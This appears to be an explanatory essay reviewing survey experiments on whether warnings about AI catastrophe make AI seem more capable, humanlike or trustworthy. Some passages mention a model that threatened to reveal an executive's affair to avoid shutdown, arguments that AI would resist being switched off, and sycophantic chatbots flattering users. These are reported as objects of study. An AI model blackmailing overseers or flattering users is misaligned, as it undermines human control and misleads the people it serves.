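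The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median, or middle answer, rose from 50% to 70%, but this was the smallest increase the answer scale allowed. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported figures are the midpoints of those ranges.

Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. That ratio compares the best-fitting chance of a rise, 29 out of 35, with an even chance, and it overstates the evidence because the best-fitting value was chosen to fit the same data. A Bayes factor that starts by treating every possible chance of a rise as equally likely is about 590, which is still very strong evidence that the answers went up. It doesn't show why they did. These people had just spent an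 hour with a speaker who was arguing for a high estimate, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt pressure to agree with him.

People who already knew more about the subject were less likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly reports that AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading articles about AI safety, but the change was too small for the researchers to say that the reading had an effect.

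### Two studies with a comparison group

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young describe four polls, of about 570 Americans in total, on which arguments for AI risk the public finds persuasive. Grace calls the work "small and scrappy". Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again.

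In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a fifth of the rise in Georgiadis's surveys. Her articles and videos were probably richer than a short argument, so some of the difference may be real.

One of the eleven arguments was a placebo. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates less than most of the real arguments but more than two of them, and people rated it the third most compelling. A commenter on LessWrong (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*) noted that it may be a compelling argument about music. If 500 people split evenly among eleven arguments, only about 45 read each one, so the exact ranking means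 little. Still, the placebo's results suggest that some of the change in estimates in such studies comes from answering the same question twice, or from being told that a threat is coming, regardless of the argument's content.

The results also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider, or pressed a button for a range. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to a number you don't remember. People with buttons gave lower estimates before reading anything. Young suspects that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers feel acceptable. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The Harvard scale had a single option below 5%, which may be one reason the Harvard audience's initial estimates were so high, although people who attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds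 It, Everyone Dies* probably worry more than most.

Even the direction of the effect depended on small choices. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while only 7 raised it. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The argument from expert opinion did worst, possibly because it mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%. The average starting estimate was 24%, so that figure may have reassured people. Newspaper articles about AI risk often include both a sceptic's reply and a similar figure, so a real warning could raise or lower estimates.

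Johanna Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, ran the study that separates the effect of a warning from the effect of its tone. For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about existential risk ("x-risk"). One focused on the danger, one stressed promising work to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

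All three articles raised the ratings, and the frightening one raised them most. Among its readers, 9% gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Roniger's analysis suggests that fear produced most of the effect, and that the frightening article would have raised ratings more if readers had found it more credible. She cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter also noted that, because she used only one article for each tone, some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

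### The power hidden in the estimate

These studies show that warnings can make people expect catastrophe, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The criti-hype claim depends on how much of this effect comes from a belief that AI will be powerful.

If only a very powerful AI could cause extinction, a consistent person's estimate is the product of two others:

chance of extinction from AI = chance that AI becomes powerful enough × chance of extinction if it does

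Suppose a viewer of one of Georgiadis's videos raises her estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by the average amount, from 13.5% to 20.3%. Before the video, she might have thought there was a 45% chance that AI would become powerful enough to cause extinction and a 30% chance that it would then do so, which gives 0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5%. Changing either belief alone could bring her to 20.3%. She could decide that powerful AI would be more dangerous, raising the 30% to 45%, or that it is more likely to be built, raising the 45% to about 68%. Only the second change would support the critics, but the survey records both as the same 6.8-point rise.

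Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will cause extinction must also think there is at least a 70% chance that it will become powerful enough to do so. So the critics are right about people who give high estimates. Many in the Harvard audience must expect future AI to be extraordinarily capable, at least if nobody restrains its makers. But more than half of them had put the risk at 40% or higher before Soares spoke, so the talk did not give them that belief. For a typical member of the public, this minimum is too low to matter. The woman in the example only has to think there is at least a 20.3% chance of very powerful AI, and she already thought the chance was 45%.

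Even that limit disappears if weak AI can cause a disaster. A mediocre program in charge of nuclear missiles could kill a great many people by mistaking a flock of geese for an attack. Roniger's articles covered both AI that escapes control and misuse by people, such as autonomous weapons and engineered pandemics. In Grace and Young's polls, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people using AI to build catastrophic tools. Arguments about powerful new agents, such as AI as a rival species, raised them less. The differences are small and the polls were rough, but they don't suggest that people are most frightened by impressive machines.

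All three articles in Roniger's study said that future systems may become so powerful that they lead to catastrophe, yet the frightening article raised risk ratings more than the hopeful one. Because the articles shared that claim, the gap more likely came from what they said about controlling AI, or from their tone. The claim about power may still account for some of the difference between all three groups and the control group.

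The questions also differ in how much power they take for granted:

| Study | Comparison group | Change after the warning | Does the question assume powerful AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | People who saw no headlines | +0.25 to +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | No |
| Roniger | Control group | Highest risk rating: 9% of readers of the frightening article, 2% of the control group | No |
| Otto, on Georgiadis's surveys | None | Average estimate from 13.5% to 20.3% | No |
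| Harvard event | None | Average estimate from 50.5% to 56.9% | Partly: it assumes that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded |
| AI Impacts | Readers of an argument about music | Average estimate up by about 1.3 points | Yes |

Grace and Young asked people to suppose that humanity develops very advanced AI. Anyone who follows that instruction can raise their estimate only by finding such AI more dangerous, so a rise in this poll is no evidence for the criti-hype claim. On the other questions, people could also raise their estimates because they expect AI to become more powerful. If warnings work largely by making AI look powerful, they should raise estimates less when people have already been told to suppose that it is. Grace and Young's poll does show the smallest rise in the table, but it also used the shortest messages, so this is only weak evidence that warnings work that way.

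### Powerful later or powerful now

The critics might reply that it doesn't matter which belief changed, because someone who takes extinction seriously has accepted that the industry is building something momentous. That reasonably describes people who think extinction is likely, but their belief is about future systems.

People's estimates of the risk of extinction in the next century imply almost nothing about how capable they think AI is now. Marta, the receptionist who came to expect great things of AI in ten years but rated today's AI no higher, is being consistent. The experiments that come closest to measuring perceptions of AI's present ability don't show a clear rise. Study 3's effect on AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms was small and not statistically significant after adjustment, and Hou and colleagues found no clear change in whether people expected AI to match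 doctors or teachers.

Estimates over short periods are more informative. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within five years must think today's systems are fairly close to being able to cause it, unless they expect a sudden breakthrough or a disaster caused by weak AI. Roniger asked how likely existential and large-scale disasters were within five and ten years. Answers to the existential questions followed the same pattern as the general risk ratings, with the frightening article raising estimates most. This is the best evidence among the extinction studies that a warning might make present AI look more advanced. It is still indirect, because a reader who learns that nobody has a reliable way to control AI could raise their five-year estimate without thinking AI is any more capable.

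Asking about danger and intelligence separately would remove most of this doubt. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults about the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years and, separately, about the likelihood that AI will become more intelligent than people. The poll didn't test a warning, but researchers could put the same questions to people who have read one and to people who haven't. If those who read the warning gave higher estimates for extinction but not for intelligence, the warning would have made AI seem more dangerous without making it seem more powerful.

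## Do they make AI seem more humanlike?

Warnings about AI catastrophe often describe a system that wants something, hides it and outwits the people in charge. Readers may decide that AI has a will of its own without also deciding that it is better at medicine or teaching than they had thought. Critics of hype object to both beliefs.

### What readers wrote about a chatbot

Hou and colleagues gave 97 people the Doomsday packet, three articles on the dangers of AI. Before and after reading, participants also looked at a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot and described it in a few sentences. The researchers used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, to count the phrases in each description that treated the chatbot as human.

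The judge counted a phrase as humanlike if its verb normally describes people, such as "thinks" or "wants", or if it presented the AI as acting by itself instead of as a tool that someone uses. Under these rules, "the model answers the question" is humanlike and "the model outputs an answer" is not.

The researchers checked the judge against their own reading of 100 descriptions. They agreed with 94% of the phrases it flagged (precision), and it caught 92% of the phrases they flagged (recall). In a batch containing 100 humanlike phrases, such a judge would find 92, miss 8 and wrongly flag about 6, for a total of 98. The two kinds of error nearly cancel, so they are unlikely to have produced a rise between the first description and the second, unless the judge made different mistakes on each.

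Doomsday readers used more humanlike phrases after reading than before. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only BF10 = 2.671. In their appendix, they class values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, values above 3 as moderate evidence and values above 10 as strong. A factor of 2.671 would raise a 50% prior probability of a change to about 73%.

The "strong" label for 2.671 is probably a mistake, because Hou and colleagues describe a larger factor from the same task, 2.893 in favour of no difference, as weak evidence. The labels would still be inconsistent if the figures were natural logarithms. A figure of 2.671 would then mean a factor of about 14, which is strong, but the "weak" 2.893 would mean about 18.

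The two pictures also differed, and the second may have shown a chattier or more sympathetic chatbot. The change in the other four groups would show how much the picture contributed, but the test of the Doomsday packet measured change only among its own readers, as did the test on losing control.

Even a firm rise in humanlike language would be better evidence of a change in vocabulary than of a change in belief. People write that a chatbot "apologises" or "suggests a restaurant" much as they say that a car refuses to start. The Doomsday articles were also full of such verbs, with models that "chose" to blackmail and a game-playing system that learned to backstab its allies, so participants may have picked up the style from them.

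### Changing the words and keeping the facts

Hou and colleagues' main experiment tested this kind of wording. For the four neutral groups, they wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. The humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". To make the second version, they changed the verbs or rewrote sentences so that people used the AI to do something instead of the AI doing it alone. About half of the 337 people who read about language models got the humanlike version, as did about half of the 381 who read about recommendation systems.

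The researchers then compared how much opinions changed with each version. Among those who read about language models, for example, the share who expected AI to match human teachers rose by 4 percentage points with humanlike wording and fell by 1 point with plain wording, a difference of 5 points.

The result on the teacher question was the strongest hint of an effect among these comparisons, but it was inconclusive (BF10 = 1.60, p = .052). Hou and colleagues made 26 comparisons, 13 for each technology, so chance would produce about one result that extreme. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors between 3.82 and 9.17, and was again inconclusive on the teacher question. The outcome closest to agency was how much people blame the AI system itself when something goes wrong, and the evidence there favoured no difference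 by 7.32 to 1.

These results are good evidence against a sizeable effect of wording but weaker evidence against a small one. Hou and colleagues reran the analysis for each technology, assuming that any real effect would be about half as large. For language models, only two of the seven outcomes that had favoured no difference still passed the threshold of 3. For recommendation systems, three of ten did. The direction of the evidence hardly changed, but 718 people are too few to distinguish a very small effect from none.

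None of the 13 outcomes measured whether people believed that AI thinks, feels or wants anything. The comparison therefore shows that humanlike wording had little effect on opinions about jobs, blame, control and safety, but not whether it made readers see more of a mind in AI. The writing task provides more direct evidence on that question. Among people who read about language models, the humanlike and plain versions led to the same change in their use of humanlike phrases, with a Bayes factor of nearly 18 in favor of no difference. The result for recommendation systems was inconclusive.

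People whose articles said that language models "think" and "understand" did not start writing that way more than the others did, which makes it less likely that the Doomsday readers were just copying verbs. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is reasonable, but the Doomsday packet can't confirm it, because the researchers kept its original wording and never wrote a plain version.

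A plain version of the blackmail story, for example, could say that researchers gave a model a company's emails and that its output included a threat to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. If readers of both versions were equally convinced that AI has motives, the cause would be the events described rather than the wording. That result seems likely, because a threat made to avoid being switched off implies a wish to stay on, even when reported drily.

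### Introducing AI as a friend

People's beliefs about the minds of machines can change in a few minutes. In a November 2024 experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The experiment varied how the videos presented AI but not how dangerous they made it seem, and none of the videos was a warning.

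The videos ran for less than five minutes and shared a narrator, an introduction and an explanation of how language models learn from data. One presented the models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools, with examples of tasks and advice on writing requests. The third presented them as companions that show empathy and adopt personalities, and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". It showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a labelled box.

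Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The list included having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into three groups based on which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

| Capacities | Average rating, companion video | Average rating, all other participants |
|---|---|---|
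| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions and beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised both the cognitive and the emotional ratings by about half a point, roughly 9% of the scale's range. It also raised answers to a direct question about how humanlike the models are from 2.15 to 2.62, a modest effect of roughly d = 0.38, calculated from the published statistics. The machine and tool videos did not measurably change the mental-capacity ratings, so accurately explaining next-word prediction did not measurably reduce how much of a mind people saw in the models.

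Some of the effect could come from viewers repeating what the video had told them, since the survey instructions asked them to answer from their prior experience and "what you just learned in the video". But the difference remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were at least generalising beyond the script. They still rated AI's emotional capacities at only 2.15 on average, close to the bottom of the scale.

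The cognitive group matters most for the criti-hype claim because it includes "having intelligence", "knowing things" and "reasoning about things", which are close to perceived capability. Making AI seem more like a person also made it seem cleverer, which is the link critics of humanlike description worry about. But the companion video praised the models directly, calling them "social and intelligent beings", so viewers didn't have to infer intelligence from friendliness.

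In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had a similar effect, although participants overall gave the models lower cognitive ratings than in 2024 (5.22 against 5.58). Before rating the models, some participants answered eight factual questions with the help of a made-up model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Among those who watched the companion video, participants who had used Theta rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not. Seeing a model make mistakes seems to have weakened the video's effect, but the researchers found no clear effect of using Theta when they combined all the video groups.

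Hou and colleagues' null result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' result because Hou and colleagues changed the wording but not the facts, while Chen and colleagues changed the wording, the pictures and what people learned about the models, and then asked about minds directly. A catastrophe warning, like the companion video, contains new claims about what AI is like, but they are about deceit and ambition instead of empathy. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may judge each capacity separately, as they do when they accept that an animal can suffer without granting it everything else that humans have. If so, a story about a scheming AI could raise ratings for intentions, beliefs and self-awareness while leaving ratings for compassion unchanged or lowering them.

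### An AI that wants to keep running

Part of the reason to expect such a rise is a survey that predates ChatGPT. *How AI's Self-Prolongation Influences People's Perceptions of Its Autonomous Mind* (Vuong, La and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 266 Americans who in 2018 had described an encounter with an AI. Participants said how far they agreed that the AI "seeks continued functioning" and that it "has a mind of its own". Those who agreed more with the first statement tended to agree more with the second, and the link was stronger among people more familiar with AI.

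The proposed explanation is that people treat the urge to survive as a sign of a mind, because living things try to survive. That would make the blackmail story in the Doomsday packet especially effective at making AI seem humanlike, since it is about a model trying to prevent its own shutdown. Many warnings about loss of control also say that AI would resist shutdown, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

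The paper's title claims influence, but its data are answers collected at a single time. Someone who already believes that an AI has a mind may conclude that it must want to survive, so the influence could run the other way. A third factor could also produce both beliefs. If half of a sample grew up on films about killer robots and agreed with both statements, while the other half never watched them and disagreed with both, the two beliefs would correlate perfectly even if neither affected the other. An experiment testing this influence would have to give some people a story about an AI that resists shutdown and others a comparable story without the resistance, then ask both groups about the AI's mind.

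Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) also studied the relationship between fear of AI and how independent people think it is. In *Suspicious of AI?*, they surveyed 300 Americans about conspiracy beliefs, such as that governments and companies use AI to monitor everyone, or that AI collects information to control humanity. They measured the links between answers with the correlation coefficient r, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

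People who thought AI could operate without human help tended to believe more of these theories (r = .32) and to see AI as more of a threat to society (r = .28). Both links are modest. An r of .28 means that differences in one answer account for about 8% of the differences in the other. The wording of the questions may explain part of the first link, since anyone who agrees that AI "intentionally" gathers information to control humanity already assumes that it can act on its own.

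Zhao and colleagues followed the survey with three experiments, which mostly showed that making AI seem more independent causes people to see it as more dangerous. They told some participants that a shopping app's recommendation system, ShopWise, worked without instructions from its users, and told others that it needed them. Participants who were told it worked independently saw more threat to society (3.31 versus 2.66 on a seven-point scale) and believed more conspiracy theories. The criti-hype claim requires the reverse effect, that seeming dangerous makes AI seem more capable, or at least more of an agent.

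The same experiments also happened to test that reverse direction. Zhao and colleagues varied whether the system served its users' interests or those of the company behind it, and asked all participants how autonomous it seemed. The system that served the company was the more threatening of the two, though working against users is an ordinary harm, far from catastrophe. The second experiment replaced ShopWise with a bank's chatbot, and the third returned to the shopping app with participants in both the United States and China.

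| Experiment | Threat to society: serves users | Threat to society: serves company | Autonomy: serves users | Autonomy: serves company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 people | 2.82 | 3.16 | 3.51 | 4.32 |
| Banking chatbot, 400 people | 2.80 | 3.35 | 3.20 | 3.38 |
| Shopping app, 797 people | 2.51 | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.98 |

In the first experiment, people who read that the system served the company rated it as clearly more autonomous. That difference did not recur in the other two experiments, which used revised materials. In the last and largest experiment, perceived threat rose by almost a point while perceived autonomy barely changed. People can evidently become much more worried about an AI system without thinking it any more autonomous.

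A defender of the criti-hype claim could reply that participants blamed the company because it is the obvious culprit when an app serves its owner. In a story about a scheming AI, the danger comes from the system's own aims, so a reader who believes the story must also believe that the AI has aims. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that any frightening message makes AI seem more like an agent, but not against the narrower idea that stories about AI with its own motives do.

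If such stories do make AI seem more autonomous, they might also make it seem more intelligent. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, people who thought AI more autonomous also tended to think it more intelligent (r = .42), and the companion video raised ratings of both intentions and intelligence. But people who saw AI as a greater threat to society rated it as hardly any more intelligent than others did (r = .05), and those who felt personally threatened rated it only slightly higher (r = .18). If the critics were right, both links would probably be stronger, although a survey of existing opinions can't show how a warning would change them.

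## Do they make people trust AI more or want more of it?

According to the criti-hype claim, warnings about AI ultimately help sell it. This could be true even if the warnings frighten people, as long as those people go on to rely on AI, pay for it or support the companies that build it. Researchers have tested this more often than they have tested whether warnings make AI seem more capable, and their results mostly go against the claim. People who read bad news about AI usually trust it a little less and want less of it, or show no clear change. But most of the bad news in these experiments was about ordinary harms, not catastrophe, and almost all the results record what people said rather than what they did.

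### One sentence about the end of humanity

The largest experiment to measure support for AI after a catastrophic message used a very short message. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some participants then read that, according to some people, AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Others read that it can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and the rest read both sentences or neither.

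Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers reversed the scores on the ban question and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 to 4.

| What people read | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| The positive sentence | 2.59 |
| The "end of humanity" sentence | 2.41 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |

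Neither the positive nor the negative sentence changed support significantly compared with reading nothing. The only significant difference was between the two sentences, and it was small (d = 0.17). Later researchers have cited these results as 58%, 59% and 55% support for the first three groups, but Bingaman and colleagues report averages rather than percentages.

The 0.09-point fall in support has a margin of error of roughly 0.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.03. The one-sentence warning about the end of humanity may well have reduced support for AI, but it can't have raised it much. The null result is therefore better evidence that warnings don't raise support than that they leave it unchanged.

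Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures. One set showed Skynet and Ultron, the AI villains of the Terminator and Avengers films, and another showed Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants. The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the sentences. Of the 16 combinations, the villains with the "end of humanity" sentence produced the lowest support, at 2.22, and the voice assistants with the positive sentence produced the highest, at 2.70. If showing AI as terrifyingly powerful made people want more of it, support should have been among the highest in the group that saw the villains with that sentence. Each combination had only about 120 people, so the exact ranking is uncertain, and people may not treat a film villain as evidence about real technology.

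A longer catastrophic message didn't make people more favorable to AI either. People who read Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet rated AI's effect on society lower afterwards, and slightly fewer said they would prefer an AI doctor or teacher.

### Four hundred words about ordinary harms

In *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (*Science Communication*, 2025), Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen found much larger effects with a longer text. In May 2024 they surveyed an online panel matched to the American population by age, gender, education, region and race. A control group of 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. In addition to the definition, 829 people read a mock news article about AI's benefits and 877 read one about its risks. Each article was just over 400 words long.

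The article about risks described harms short of catastrophe. It warned that students might stop learning to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers, and it also covered serious errors, harm by unfeeling robots and increased surveillance. Several of these harms come from AI doing its job badly, so the article gave readers less reason to be impressed than a story about a machine that could end civilisation would.

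The table shows how far each article moved answers on seven-point scales, compared with the control group.

| What people rated | Article about benefits | Article about risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI's future impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
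| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Agreement that scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

The second and third rows are identical, including the p-values that Palm and colleagues report. Two questions could produce the same four numbers, but a copying error is more likely. The results for support are therefore less certain than the rest, although their direction is probably right because every other answer shifted toward the articles' position.

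The control group is also a problem because it was more than one and a half times as large as either article group. Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so this filter didn't apply to them. If that explains the difference in size, the control group kept careless respondents whom the other groups lost. The researchers may instead have assigned more people to it. Either way, the two article groups went through the same filter, and they ended up about 0.9 points apart on support.

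A fall of 0.67 is roughly 0.4 standard deviations, judging from the published p-values, or about four times the fall that Bingaman and colleagues measured after one sentence. The longer text probably explains much of the difference. The subject may explain some of it too, since a child who can't write is easier to picture than the end of humanity.

Although the article was about ordinary harms, these figures are useful for testing criti-hype because participants were randomly assigned what to read. The fall of 0.67 is therefore the article's net effect, including any awe it inspired. If each extra point of perceived capability added 0.3 points to support, the article would have had to raise perceived capability by about 2.2 points on a seven-point scale just to cancel the fall. No experiment on warnings has found a rise anywhere near that size. A catastrophe warning might inspire more awe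 than this article did, but that awe would also have to outweigh the fear the warning caused.

Readers of the article about risks attached more importance to federal regulation, contrary to the critics' prediction that frightened people will defer to the industry. This suggests that bad news makes people less willing to leave AI to its makers. The readers may still have thought AI was powerful, since people often want governments to control powerful things.

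### Trust in a particular chatbot

Support for developing AI is an opinion about society, while trust in a particular system is closer to what a company needs from its customers. The German experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues compared articles about ordinary risks with articles about progress, and defined trust as being willing to rely on the chatbot and feeling safe doing so. Among people whose article described the chatbot without any special wording, those who read about progress trusted it 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale than those who read about risks. This was the only effect of framing in the experiment that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes.

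As with the usefulness ratings, the gap in trust depended on how the article described the chatbot. Averaged over the plain, warm and precise descriptions, readers of the progress article trusted it only about 0.14 points more than readers of the risk article. In the second experiment, where participants used a chatbot after reading, the gap was 0.11 points and not statistically significant. These gaps may exist because praise raised trust, rather than because discussing risk lowered it. The risk article did not produce more trust overall in either experiment, contrary to the criti-hype claim.

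Warnings inside the product are a different test because people read them while using the AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied labels about sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them even when they are wrong. This is an ordinary harm rather than a catastrophic one. The researchers analysed answers from 2,610 people who had discussed a dispute of their own, such as one over leaving somebody out, with a chatbot instructed to take their side.

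One group saw no label. A second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, which changed nothing the researchers measured. A third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth group's banner also said that this harms people's relationships and well-being. The table compares the third and fourth groups with the group that saw no label, in standard deviations.

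| What people reported | Label about flattery | Label about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust in the chatbot | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

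Seeing a label slightly lowered both people's trust in the chatbot and their stated wish to come back. If the criti-hype claim were right, both would have risen. The effect on trust in the chatbot's performance was −0.11, which means the average person who saw a label trusted its performance less than about 54% of those who saw none did.

These results also count against the theory in The Straits Times that warnings raise trust by making the speaker seem candid. A banner admitting a chatbot's flaws makes its maker look candid, but trust fell. The theory may still hold for a chief executive giving an interview, since listeners can admire a speaker's honesty without liking the product more.

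A study of catastrophe warnings would benefit especially from separating performance trust, which concerns whether a system does its job well, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is honest and well-meaning. People lost some of both kinds of trust in a flattering chatbot. A story about an AI that blackmails its way out of being shut down might lower moral trust but raise performance trust, because successful blackmail takes skill. An experiment that asked only one general question about trust would miss these opposite effects.

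### Using what you don't trust

Critics reply to all these results that people often use things they distrust. Many people who complain about social media open it every day. If the same is true of AI, a warning could lower trust without driving away any customers.

Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) gave this pattern its name in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*. They proposed that people's willingness to use AI exceeds their trust in it, and tested the idea with two survey experiments. The first was a conjoint analysis, which varies several features of a hypothetical product at once to see which ones change people's answers. The products included self-driving cars, AI for general surgery, social media moderation, police surveillance and armed drones. The second examined why people would use technology they don't trust. According to Palm and colleagues' summary, the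 main reasons were that people expected future versions to be more trustworthy and believed the benefits exceeded the risks. *Beyond the machine*, an article on public trust in AI, likewise describes a tension between how people weigh risks and benefits and their remaining reservations about privacy, bias and control.

Some of the products are a poor guide to consumer behaviour. Ordinary people don't buy armed drones or police surveillance systems, so "using" them presumably means approving of someone else's use. Someone else often decides whether people use everyday products, too. If a dental clinic adds an AI assistant to its booking software, the software's users will use the assistant whether or not they trust it.

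The trust paradox explains how AI companies can survive warnings, but the criti-hype claim is that they gain from them, which requires use to rise. Suppose that 40% of people trust chatbots and 60% use them, and a warning then cuts trust to 30% and use to 58%. The paradox is now stronger, because the gap between trust and use has widened from 20 points to 28, but the companies have lost customers.

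Kreps and colleagues' results suggest one way a catastrophe warning could raise AI use even while trust falls. If people put up with today's AI because they expect future versions to be better, a warning that makes future AI sound extraordinary might strengthen that expectation. But Palm and colleagues describe it as an expectation that later versions will be more trustworthy, whereas people who warn of catastrophe say those versions will be harder to control. Which part of the message would matter more is unknown, because none of the experiments described here has given people a catastrophe warning and then recorded whether they use AI more.

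### Subscriptions, thermostats and chat logs

The closest researchers have come to asking about sales is an experiment on environmental harm. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Some read that AI could cut the energy use of buildings. Others read that AI, with ChatGPT as an example, could use energy on a scale that rivals entire nations. A control group read neither.

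Like criti-hype, the second message makes AI sound enormous, by comparing the electricity needed to put AI into every Google search with Ireland's annual consumption. It makes no claim about whether AI is clever, so it is a better test of whether big, alarming claims attract customers than of whether they make AI seem more capable.

Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. Positive numbers in the table mean that people wanted more AI.

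| What people expected or preferred | Message about saving energy | Message about consuming energy |
|---|---|---|
| Change in their chatbot use over the next six months | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a paid chatbot subscription | +8.0 | −4.1 (not significant) |
| An AI thermostat over a traditional one | +11.2 | +2.3 (not significant) |

The pessimistic message lowered expected chatbot use by more than nine points (first row), which doesn't fit the conclusion Brodeur and colleagues draw from the thermostat results, that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". A better explanation may be that each message mainly affected the products it described. The pessimistic message was about chatbots, and the optimistic one, which was about buildings, made people keener on AI thermostats, fridges and washing machines. The exception is the paid chatbot subscription,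 which also became more attractive after the optimistic message. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group all these products together as "AI".

The subscription result is the most relevant to criti-hype because it involves money. Interest in subscribing fell by 4.1 points, with a margin of error of about 6.7 points, judging from the published p-value. The message could therefore have cut interest by as much as 11 points or raised it by about 3, which would be a small gain on a 200-point scale. The researchers learned little from asking about cancelling a subscription, because only 397 participants had one.

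Brodeur and colleagues also caution that people who say they will subscribe may not do so, because of cost or household circumstances. People gave these answers within minutes of reading, and research on warnings about other products suggests that a warning's effects can change after a delay.

Silva Luna and colleagues may have collected some evidence of actual behaviour without using it. They excluded 180 of the 1,048 people who completed the survey in their second experiment, for sending the chatbot no message or for giving the same answers throughout many blocks of questions. The risk article may have put some people off using the chatbot, in which case excluding those who sent no message would hide part of its effect. If more people sent no message after the progress article than after the risk article, that would support the critics. The researchers have published their data, so others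 may be able to check which group sent fewer messages.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies that recorded everyday use. Its browser extension passes each chatbot reply to a second AI model, which looks for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. These are also ordinary harms. For one week the extension recorded problems without showing them, and for a second week it displayed a flag under each suspect reply. The 45 participants were frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude.

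During the second week, the extension showed warnings on 44% of replies, mostly for minor problems. Participants' ratings of how often chatbots are correct fell from 4.07 to 3.87 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant drop. Their general trust in chatbots barely changed, from 3.27 to 3.20. They used chatbots slightly more, with the number of replies they received rising about 10%, from 3,171 to 3,503.

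The study can't show that warnings caused this result, although it resembles the trust paradox and perhaps criti-hype. Without a control group, we can't rule out that participants simply had more to ask in the second week. The researchers also paid up to $40 for feedback on the flags. Participants could earn the full amount by rating every flag they saw, so they didn't have to chat more, but the payment may still have led them to look for flags.

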